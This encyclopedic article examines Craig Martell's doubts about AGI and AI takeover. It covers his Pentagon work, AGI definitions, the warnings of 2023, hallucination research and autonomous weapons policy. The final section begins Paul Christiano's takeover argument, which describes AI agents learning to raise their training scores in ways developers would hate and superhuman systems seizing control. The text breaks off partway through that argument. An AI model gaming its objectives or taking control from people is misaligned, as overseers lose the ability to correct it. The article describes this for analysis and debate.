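# Craig Martell's doubts about artificial general intelligence and AI takeover

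## Martell's position and the claims about AGI in 2023 and 2024

Craig Martell is a computer scientist who served as the first chief digital and artificial intelligence officer of the US Department of Defense, from June 2022 to the spring of 2024. In talks and interviews since 2022, he has argued that AI is a form of statistics, that language models produce fluent text without reasoning, and that talk of Skynet or of a single decisive AI weapon misleads people. Meanwhile, the heads of the largest AI companies were telling legislators that AI might soon outdo people at most things and might endanger humanity. Martell has seldom used the term "artificial general intelligence" in public, and his clearest remark about it dates from April 2025, so he and the company heads were only partly discussing the same subject in 2023 and 2024.

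### From language research to the Pentagon

Martell's field is natural language processing, the branch of computer science that produced language models. He earned his doctorate at the University of Pennsylvania in 2005 and became a tenured professor at the Naval Postgraduate School. He then led AI teams at LinkedIn and ran machine learning at Dropbox and Lyft. When the Department of Defense made the appointment public in *DoD Announces Dr. Craig Martell as Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, it gave this career as its reason for hiring him.

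The Pentagon had formed the new office out of four older ones that dealt with data, AI and software. In the written *Statement of Dr. Craig Martell, Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2023), Martell told a House subcommittee that the office's functions were to write policy, remove obstacles to adoption, build shared infrastructure, and spread proven tools. These functions were about getting AI into use and did not include studying its long-term risks. The dangers Martell discussed, such as biased data and unpredicted behavior, were those of systems already in use or close to it. He wrote that AI was not "a singular, monolithic technology" but a collection of applications, each with its own data and its own measure of success. That view is natural for someone who has to decide whether a given tool is good enough for a given job, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea of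 a single general intelligence.

Martell became chief technology officer of the data-security company Cohesity in 2024 and of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin in June 2025.

### What people meant by AGI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Given some text, the network computes a probability for each token that might follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, introduced the general public to such models, and much of what people said about AGI in 2023 was a reaction to it or to GPT-4, the stronger model released that March.

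Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a system that matches people across most or all kinds of cognitive work, but definitions vary, even within OpenAI. In OpenAI's 2018 Charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work with economic value. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A very clever system that still needed a person to direct it at every step would meet the second, looser definition but not the Charter's.

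The term "artificial general intelligence" first appeared in a 1997 article on military technology, in which Mark Gubrud described systems that could stand in for human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. In November 2023, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine existing definitions in *Position: Levels of AGI* and found problems with each. They raised two objections to the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which relies on economic value. Some parts of intelligence, such as emotional intelligence, have no clear market price. Economic value also appears only once somebody puts a system to work, so a fully capable system might never qualify if the law kept it out of offices.

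Their own proposal replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is generality, the range of tasks a system can handle. The other is performance, which is measured against skilled adults at every level above the lowest.

| Level | Standard | General systems, September 2023 | Narrow systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 | Simple rule-based programs |
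| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | None | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

A system earns a level in the "general" column by reaching that level's standard on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Physical work does not count. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at level 2, but Morris and colleagues rated them level 1 overall because they were only at level 1 in mathematics and factual accuracy.

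The grid also shows how far apart definitions of AGI were. The researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the leading language models already were AGI, because they could do many different things. Morris and colleagues put that definition at level 1 and the OpenAI Charter's at level 4, so by the Charter's definition the same models were three levels short of AGI.

One of their principles was that a definition of AGI should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine need not think or understand as people do to qualify. Martell's complaint that language models predict words without reasoning is about how the models work. Under this kind of definition, it counts against AGI only if the method also limits what the models can achieve.

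Nobody has settled the matter since. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers still complained of a "lack of empirical grounding" and proposed a new set of cognitive abilities to test. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that give AGI less weight than its 2018 Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### The warnings of 2023

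The public argument began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The letter described an "out-of-control race" to build "digital minds" that even their makers could not understand or reliably control, and asked, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" It gathered more than 31,000 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks and the founder of the Montreal institute Mila, signed early, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* (2023). None of the leading labs announced a pause.

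At the start of May, Geoffrey Hinton, another of the field's founders, left Google and told the New York Times that he no longer thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. According to the transcript by Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs. Altman replied about jobs. The psychologist Gary Marcus, sitting beside him, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then said it was that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong." He asked for licensing and testing of models above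 some threshold of capability. He sounded rather like Martell when he described GPT-4, the model OpenAI was selling, as "a tool, not a creature" and said it was good at tasks but not at whole jobs.

Two weeks later Altman signed a much starker statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated 30 May, presented a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Hinton and Bengio also signed it, but Meta's leaders did not. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, put the number of signers at more than 350. The sentence includes no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen, which probably helps explain why so many people could agree to it. The signatures are evidence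 that the heads of three leading labs took existential risk seriously, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, but the statement gives no argument that they were right to.

On 5 July, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence "could arrive this decade" and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody yet knew how to steer or control such a system. Existing methods relied on people judging a model's output, which they would not be able to do for systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability to work on the problem, with the goal of solving the core of it in four years. The company explained in a footnote that it chose the word "superintelligence" over "AGI" to stress a much higher level of capability. It also promised the new team 20% of the computing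 power it had secured to date. Fortune (2024) reported the following May, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team never got anything close to that. The broken promise is relevant to how OpenAI ranked the problem in practice, but not to whether its forecast was sound.

The most detailed forecast came from Amodei, who testified to the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) based his forecast on the growing power of AI systems. He argued that a system's power depends roughly on the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the algorithms. The number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these trends amounted to between six- and twentyfold growth a year.

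From this he predicted that within two to three years, by July 2026, AI might become good enough at science and engineering to help many more people cause large-scale destruction, above all with biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether models could supply the steps that an attacker cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could supply some of them, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei expected later models to supply the rest unless developers put safeguards in place. He thought loss of control over AI was further off and gave no date for it. He wrote that such risks "might sound like science fiction", but he believed they were "at least potentially real".

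Bengio spoke at the same hearing, which Hendrix (2023) also published in *Transcript*. He told the senators that he and other leading researchers had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive "within a few years or decades". Bengio worried about the near end of that range, around five years, because it would leave too little time to prepare.

All of these people were extrapolating. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that superintelligence "seems far off now", and Amodei described most AI systems of the day as passive things that only talk to their users. Martell could be entirely right about the models of 2023 without any of these forecasts being wrong. He and the forecasters disagreed over how much one could infer from those models about the models of 2026 or 2030.

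### What AI researchers expected

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed a broader sample of the field than company heads and famous professors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, the largest survey of its kind. The survey ran in October 2023, and the results came out in January 2024. The fuller journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, appeared in October 2025.

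The central question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date had been 2060. It had moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so a shift of thirteen years in the twelve months that included ChatGPT's release is striking. Researchers may have learned a great deal that year, or their estimates may follow the latest product, and the survey results can't be used to tell which.

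These dates are hard to trust because the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks, although jobs are made of tasks and a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job. The researchers could not explain the gap. Respondents who got the occupation question had first considered four specific jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them more cautious. The 50% point for all tasks also moved from 17 years away to 34 when respondents had to name a probability for a given year instead of a year for a given probability.

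The survey's results on extinction made headlines. The median respondent gave about a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% on one version of the question. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed these results. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied to critics in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions had all produced similar answers. That is a fair defense against the charge that one odd question produced the number, but it doesn't show that the respondents are good at predicting extinction. Grace and colleagues themselves warn that experts in AI research are not experts in forecasting. In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones.

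In 2023, the median estimate among working researchers put AGI more than twenty years away, so many of them also doubted that it was close. Far fewer thought the risk was not worth discussing.

### Other sceptics

Several well-known scientists said publicly that the warnings went too far, for very different reasons. Marcus told the Senate in May 2023 that "we're not that close to artificial general intelligence", and offered fifty years as a rough guess. But he also thought current systems were unreliable and their makers untrustworthy, and he wanted independent scientists to examine models before release.

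Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed Hinton and Bengio's fears of a takeover. The three had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. LeCun accepted that machines would one day match human intelligence, but argued that language models would not, because a system trained on text learns too little about the physical world and cannot plan.

The linguist Emily Bender went further and questioned whether language models understand anything. The 2021 paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which she co-wrote, describes a language model as stitching together likely sequences of words without reference to their meaning. The pause letter cites that paper first among its evidence of risk. Within days, Bender and her co-authors objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing with existing systems. Of the three,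 Bender is the closest to Martell, who also came to the subject from the study of language and thought people were mistaking fluency for thought.

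## 2023: the argument that language models predict words and do not reason

### The remarks at TechNet Cyber

In the same week that Hinton went public with his fears about machines smarter than people, Martell said that generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request, left him "scared to death". He was speaking on 3 May 2023 at TechNet Cyber, a military technology conference in Baltimore. Global Government Forum's *Agencies ‘don’t have the tools’ to head off ChatGPT threat* (2023) reported that his fear, unlike Hinton's, was about the potential of systems like ChatGPT to deceive citizens and threaten national security.

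Martell said ChatGPT "speaks fluently and authoritatively", so people believe it even when it is wrong, which makes it "a perfect tool for disinformation", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’* (2023). Hostile governments could use it to mislead Americans, who could also be misled by trusting it too much. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s AI Chief Is ‘Scared to Death’ of ChatGPT* reports that Martell asked the vendors in the hall, many of whom had come to sell AI, to work on detecting machine-written text as well as generating it. Neither fear involves a machine with aims of its own, and neither report mentions Martell discussing AI taking control.

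Lt. Gen. Robert Skinner, who ran the Defense Information Systems Agency, disagreed with Martell about how soon the Pentagon could rely on generative AI. The day before Martell's comment, Skinner had opened his keynote with an AI clone of his voice and called generative AI one of the most disruptive technologies in a very long time. When reporters asked about the comment, Skinner said he was "not scared of generative AI" and that the department would rise to the challenge. His technology officer listed data labeling among the possible uses of generative AI, while Martell said that AI tools for labeling data "just don't work" and that human experts had to do the labeling.

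Defense One also quoted a line that explains much of Martell's caution: "No model ever survives first contact with the world." Models learn from old data, so they are out of date by the time a customer gets them, and someone has to keep checking that they still work.

### The talk at DEF CON

Martell gave a fuller version of the argument on 11 August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. The abstract, published as DEF CON's *Shall we play a game?*, refers to the film *WarGames* and says that people have begun to treat language models as synonymous with AI, which it calls a "dangerous detour". VentureBeat, The Decoder's *Top Pentagon official warns against use of generative AI in military* and the security blog WeLiveSecurity (2023) covered the talk. Neither the abstract nor any of these accounts mentions AGI. Martell was talking about the chatbots of 2023 and what the military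 could safely do with them.

He began with how they work. A language model, he said, predicts the next word from the words before it.

At each step, the network divides a total probability of 1 among all the tokens in its vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The probabilities below are invented, and the example treats each word as one token.

| Possible next token | Probability (invented) |
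|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 |
| Sydney | 0.20 |
| a | 0.04 |
| All other tokens together | 0.06 |

If the software always takes the most probable token, it writes "Canberra". Developers often have it pick tokens at random, weighted by their probabilities, to make the text less repetitive, and then "Sydney" comes up one time in five. Each choice becomes part of the context for the next one, until the software picks a marker that ends the answer. If it picked "Sydney", the rest of the answer continues from "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and will probably read just as smoothly.

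The network learns to assign these probabilities during training. It computes probabilities for the next token in a piece of real text, and the training program compares them with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to that token, so a probability of 0.70 gives a penalty of about 0.36 and a probability of 0.20 gives one of about 1.61. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The penalty depends on what somebody wrote, whether or not it was true. This is a fair basis for Martell's remark in SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*, an interview from later in 2023, that commercial language models "are definitely not constrained to tell the truth".

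### Fluency, trust and checking

Martell went on to make four claims, and one can accept some of them without the others.

Martell said that developers train models for fluency. This is only partly true of training on raw text, because a model that has learned facts, such as Australia's capital, predicts the next token better than one that has learned only grammar. The claim better fits the later stage of training, in which developers reward answers that people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible made-up answer can earn more reward than admitting ignorance.

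He also believed that humans are "duped by fluency". "We evolved to treat things that speak fluently as reasoning beings," he told the audience. The accounts of the talk include no experiment to support this psychological claim. It is plausible, and it would remain true even if models could reason, because people would still be judging them by fluency, which is the wrong sign.

Martell claimed that language models' errors follow from the pursuit of fluency. When he asked ChatGPT who Craig Martell was, it answered that he was the character Stephen Baldwin played in *The Usual Suspects*.

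Finally, he said that checking a model's output is hard work, especially for people who aren't experts in the subject, and they often have the most reason to ask. He asked the audience how easily they could find the hallucinations in 30 paragraphs of generated text. Some arithmetic supports him. If a text contains 30 independent statements and each is 98% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98^30, or about 55%. The text therefore has about a 45% chance of containing at least one error, with no sign of where it is.

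Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a good example of how hard it is for a non-expert to spot a wrong answer. They asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and the other two gave equally plausible titles, each attributed to a different university. All three titles were wrong. WeLiveSecurity reported that Martell called people who don't check a model's output lazy, which seems unfair given his own point about how much work checking takes.

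### Five nines and acceptability conditions

Martell wanted developers and users to agree on what he called acceptability conditions, the measured accuracy a system must reach before anyone uses it for a given task. His example was a soldier in the field who asks a language model how to set up equipment. For that, he said, "I need five nines", or 99.999% correctness, because a wrong instruction about which part connects to which could make the equipment explode.

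That standard is much stricter than ordinary good performance. If soldiers ask a system 10,000 questions a day and it is right 95% of the time, it gives 500 wrong answers a day. At five nines, or 99.999%, it gives an average of one every ten days.

Five nines is also hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than once in 100,000 questions, a tester would need to see it answer roughly 300,000 representative questions in a row without a mistake, and would need a reliable way to grade the answers. Martell was therefore partly demanding a science of testing that did not exist in 2023. That is why he had come to a hacker conference, where he told the audience that until people know how the models break, they can't set conditions and push the industry to meet them.

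He wanted the required accuracy to depend on the use, rather than five nines everywhere. As WeLiveSecurity described the talk, the right number of hallucinations might be zero for a life-and-death decision on the battlefield, while an error rate of 20% might be fine for translating English into German. The Decoder compared the idea to the conditions that already exist for autonomous driving. This is the most practical part of Martell's argument, and it doesn't depend on whether language models reason, because a soldier needs correct instructions whatever process produced them.

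### Whether predicting words rules out reasoning

In the title of his DEF CON talk, Martell made the modest and correct point that speaking like a human does not prove that a model can reason like one. But VentureBeat reported a stronger claim, that language models "aren't actually able to reason", which Martell supported by saying that such a model is one big statistical model that predicts words from past context. This does not follow, because the training goal specifies what output the network should produce but leaves open how the network computes it. A network that has to predict what comes after "347 × 29 =" could memorize the answer if it appears in the training text. For products the network has never seen, the only dependable way to predict the next tokens is to multiply.

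Kalai and colleagues make a related point about the word "autocomplete". One can write any probability distribution over whole texts as a series of next-word probabilities. They argue that, in purely statistical terms, producing one word at a time is no more significant for a model than for a human speaker.

Experimental evidence was available ten months before the talk. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line, and the trapped discs change color. The model was trained only on lists of moves, such as "D6" or "E3", from 20 million games of random legal play. It learned to predict the next move without being given the board or the rules. On new games,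 its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

Memorizing games could not explain this. The researchers trained another copy without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games, and it still erred only 0.02% of the time on test games.

They then looked for the board inside the network by training a small program, called a probe, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

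A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use. So Li and colleagues altered the network's activity mid-computation until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, then checked which moves the network predicted. The predictions fit the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per case, against 2.68 when the researchers left the activity alone. This worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, where the errors averaged 0.06 against 2.59, so those predictions could not have come from a list of remembered games.

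Li and colleagues needed a fairly complex probe to find the board, but *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, a 2023 follow-up, reported that the network stores it in a simple, linear form. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the model as first updating its representation of the board, then using it to work out the legal moves.

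Othello is much simpler than the world that people write about, and random play gives cleaner data than human writing does. When Li and colleagues trained the model on a much smaller set of championship games instead, its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. Keeping track of a board is also easier than reasoning through an unfamiliar problem. The experiment shows that a network trained only to predict the next token can build a working model of what its data describe, though not that ChatGPT could reason in August 2023. Martell's description of the training therefore could not settle whether ChatGPT could reason. Only tests of what models can do could settle that, and the most informative ones came later, with reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering.

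### Why language models make errors

Martell's view of hallucination was closer to what researchers later found. Kalai and colleagues agree with him that errors result naturally from how developers train models, and they prove that a model would make some errors even if every sentence in its training text were true.

Their proof compares writing with judging. Imagine a test in which a program sees statements, half of them true and half false, and has to say which are which. A language model can take this test, because it gives each statement a probability, and one can count a statement as "true" when its probability is above a set threshold. A model that often fails this test will also write false statements, at a rate of at least

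2 × (rate of wrong judgments) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − (calibration error).

The second term is tiny for something like a birthday, where 364 dates are wrong for each one that is right. The last term measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the real frequencies at that threshold, and ordinary training on text keeps it small. That leaves roughly twice the rate of wrong judgments. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only guess whether one it has never seen is correct. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

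Some other errors occur because models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The network receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out first and correctly counts one.

Kalai and colleagues differ from Martell on whether the errors have to persist. Developers could teach models to answer "I don't know" in the training that follows the first stage. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have had little reason to do so because of how the field scores models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy.

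They propose that tests state a confidence target and penalize wrong answers accordingly. For a target of 90%, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0. The model that is 60% sure would lose an average of 3 points by guessing, so it would score better by abstaining. By the same formula, the penalty for a wrong answer at Martell's five nines would be 99,999 points.

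Some researchers think that no such reform can eliminate errors. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the right answer to every possible input. But that proof counts any output other than the right answer as a hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues reply that a system can decline to answer. A program that used a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would also be nearly useless, so the practical problem is how many questions a model must decline in order to be reliable on the rest.

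That depends on how well models can tell what they know. *The System Hallucination Scale* also cites evidence that larger models estimate their own accuracy reasonably well on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, though that is still well short of five nines. Three of the four people who wrote *Why Language Models Hallucinate* worked at OpenAI, which was free to train its models to abstain regardless of how outsiders scored them. But if the paper is right, Martell blamed the wrong thing, because a model that predicts tokens can make far fewer false statements provided its developers stop rewarding guesses.

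### Task Force Lima

The day before the DEF CON talk, Martell's office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), announced Task Force Lima, led by Navy captain M. Xavier Lugo, to work out where the military could use generative AI (CDAO, 2023). By the time of the *SecurityWeek* interview, the group was studying more than 160 proposed uses. In February 2024, Lugo estimated that 60% of the use cases were for a chatbot, according to Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024).

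Although Martell did not trust the models, he suggested some low-risk uses in the interview, where something other than the model could catch its errors. He stressed that he wasn't setting policy. Models could write first drafts of documents or computer code, because a person would edit the draft and a compiler would reject much of the faulty code. They might also retrieve information, if users could check the facts.

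The task force also adopted his idea of acceptability conditions. Lugo said in DefenseScoop's *Inside Task Force Lima’s exploration of 180-plus generative AI use cases* that the task force would set criteria for each use, or group of uses, and then match models to them, much as a self-driving car may be good enough for some roads but not others. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defense secretary, said most commercial language models were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles for AI.

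Task Force Lima finished in December 2024, months after Martell left the Pentagon. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) listed hallucinations, poor explainability, security weaknesses and limited testing methods as reasons for caution, and said that leaders should deploy generative AI only where it is well suited. But it found widespread opportunities and recommended starting more pilot projects quickly. It also treated shortages of computing power and skilled staff as serious obstacles. It set no numerical standard of accuracy for any use.

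The Pentagon replaced the task force with a unit meant to speed up adoption, and planned to spend $100 million on the early work. CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* lists the unit's priorities, which go well beyond first drafts and range from human resources to command and control and weapons development. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* reported that Martell's successor, Radha Plumb, kept the principle that reliability standards should differ by use.

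One of the new safeguards went against advice from the DEF CON talk. WeLiveSecurity had reported the suggestion there that humans, rather than other models, should check a model's output. By the end of 2024, the military was increasingly having several models check one another, according to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon domesticated the chatbot* (2024), on the theory that models from different makers are unlikely to make the same mistake. This would have worked for Kalai's dissertation, for which three chatbots gave three different titles. It is less reliable when models share a weakness, as in May 2025, when Meta's and Anthropic's chatbots also miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK".

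## 2022 to 2024: rejecting Skynet and the single decisive AI weapon

### Skynet

In his first week at the Pentagon, more than a year before the DEF CON talk, Martell told Bloomberg News that he didn't believe "we're ever gonna get to Skynet" (*Pentagon’s New AI Chief Vows to Crack ‘Bureaucratic Inertia’ on Tech Advances*, 2022). Skynet is the military AI system in the *Terminator* films that becomes sentient and tries to wipe out humanity. Martell said this before ChatGPT came out, and Bloomberg News reported no reason for his view.

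Much of the article was about weapons. The Pentagon was preparing to update its nearly ten-year-old policy on autonomous weapons. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, had just pointed out that no written rule banned such weapons or required a person to authorize each attack. Martell said that "whenever there are lives on the line, humans should be in the loop", and he wanted machines to be 99.999% correct before anyone deployed them. These standards may explain his confidence about Skynet, but he did not make the connection. The word "ever" also covers a much longer future than any rule for the weapons of 2022.

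### The idea that whoever has AI wins

From September 2023, Martell argued publicly against a different idea, that the first country to get AI will beat the others. He told a House Oversight subcommittee on 14 September that AI is not something where "if we have it, we win, and if they have it, we lose". He added that it is "neither a panacea nor a Pandora's box", according to the transcript in the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024).

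This time he explained why, repeating his usual point that AI is a collection of separate applications. The Pentagon needs computer vision to understand what is around its forces, language processing to search its own policies, and other methods to predict when equipment will need maintenance. The Pentagon and its adversaries can therefore each be good at one application and bad at another. Martell wanted Congress to discuss which specific capabilities the United States should build or defend against.

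He made the same point late that year in the Associated Press interview that SecurityWeek also published. Asked whether China was winning the AI arms race, he called the metaphor "somewhat flawed" because the nuclear arms race was about a single technology, while AI is a set of technologies.

Martell gave his fullest explanation at a House Armed Services subcommittee hearing on 22 March 2024, three weeks before he left the job. Representative Richard McCormick asked how the Pentagon could keep up with the pace of AI. According to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025), Martell repeated the line about the panacea and Pandora's box. He explained that having AI would not solve every American problem, and that an adversary having it would not make every American fear come true. He blamed the technology industry for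 pitching AI as "magic" and said the promise that it would "reason for us" was greatly overhyped.

McCormick objected that nearly all of America's AI chips came from one island, Taiwan, which China talked of taking over, so one country could deny AI to another. Martell agreed that chips were a national security issue and said he had been talking only about the models. That was a significant concession, because all of his separate tools need computing power. His argument is also weaker for language models than for the rest of his list. The chatbots of 2023 already used one network to write both essays and computer code, so a country with a better network could gain an advantage in many uses at once.

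The Washington Times (2024) described Martell as warning at the hearing against claims that AI could solve or cause "existential problems", but he did not use the word "existential" in the open session. His Pandora's box was about what hostile countries might do with AI, not what AI might do on its own, as in the Skynet scenario. Nobody mentioned AGI, sentience or human extinction at the September hearing or in the open part of the March one, which then continued behind closed doors. Representative Ro Khanna came closest in September, when he complained that people were overhyping AI as a form of human intelligence. He then moved on to another witness.

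### Justified confidence and the responsible person

The Associated Press also asked Martell about attack drones that people would supervise but mostly not control. He answered that the military trains with a technology until its users have "justified confidence" in it, meaning that they know when it works and when it might not. For example, he trusted the adaptive cruise control in his own car, but he thought its lane-keeping system was terrible, so he didn't use it.

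At the September hearing, Representative William Timmons raised the harder case of an AI-controlled drone swarm, whose main advantage is speed, which leaves little time for a person to step in. Martell replied that soldiers would train with the swarm repeatedly beforehand, just as they learn the conditions in which a gun is likely to jam. He said the system would still sometimes get it wrong, and whoever had decided to deploy it would be responsible. Timmons pointed out that a terrorist group might use the same technology without such care. Martell agreed completely, and said the military should treat that as another use case to train against.

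In the same exchange, he described a system that mistakes a school bus for a truck. A person working alongside it should notice the mistake, correct it and feed the correction back to improve the system. That safeguard is sensible when the person has time to look at the image, but with a swarm there might not be enough time.

By February 2024, Martell had told The Washington Times (2024) that he no longer thought it possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. The Pentagon was by then applying a 2023 policy that it interpreted as allowing it to replace human beings with human judgment. Col. Matt Strohmeyer explained to reporters how a human "in the loop" differs from a human "on the loop." With a human in the loop, software does part of the work and a person makes the decision, as when Israel's Iron Dome tracks a rocket and an operator chooses whether to intercept it.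 With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person overrides it. Some Navy ships already had weapons that could fire on incoming missiles this way.

Martell promised instead that there would always be "a responsible party" who understood the technology's limits and took responsibility for deploying it. This moves the human safeguard from the moment a system acts to the moment somebody decides to use it. It does not flatly contradict what he said in 2022, because he was talking then about decisions with lives at stake, and many autonomous decisions are trivial.

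That makes testing before deployment much more important, and Martell was frank about the Pentagon's weaknesses there. He had warned in 2023 that models go out of date. At the March hearing he said this would happen during a war, and that the department was behind industry in checking for it. "They are shipped and we continue to believe," he said. He called it the biggest task for his successor. Washington Technology's *Pentagon’s outgoing AI chief warns Congress on safety, accuracy risks* (2024) presented this as a warning about large language models, but at the hearing he was talking about AI models in general.

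Despite his doubts, Martell did not oppose autonomous weapons. At the same hearing, he agreed that autonomous aircraft would be extremely important in a war with a country such as China. His office was building a place for companies to test their software on Pentagon data and scenarios to support Replicator, a project to field thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025.

Martell never assembled these points into a case against Skynet, but together they suggest one. AI is many tools, each built for one job, and people test each tool at that job until they know its limits. A particular person then decides whether to use it and answers for the results. On this view, the danger comes from faulty tools and people who deploy them when they shouldn't, because there is no general machine mind that could turn on humanity. This describes the systems the Pentagon was buying in 2023 quite well.

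### The argument that AI could take over

People who worry about AI takeover are mostly thinking of a different kind of system. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, has been one of the main proponents of the argument, and he was already making it in Martell's time. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) warned an audience that the talk would be "a little bit on the crazier end". By November 2026, when he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation.

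*Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reported the definition of takeover that Christiano gave there. AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots" on Earth, as humans do today, and one person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. He thought many people would probably die, and that even if they didn't, humans would no longer govern themselves.

The argument has four main premises.

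1. Developers will build systems that pursue goals and are much better than people at almost everything. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, argued that this could happen quickly once AI can do AI research. Better training methods would produce better automated researchers, which would then find still better methods. He said that full automation of the research could take anywhere from several months to several years.

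2. Training will not reliably give these systems the goals their developers intended. Developers train AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, partly by scoring their attempts and adjusting the network so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. But the score is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and a system can learn to raise it in ways they would hate.

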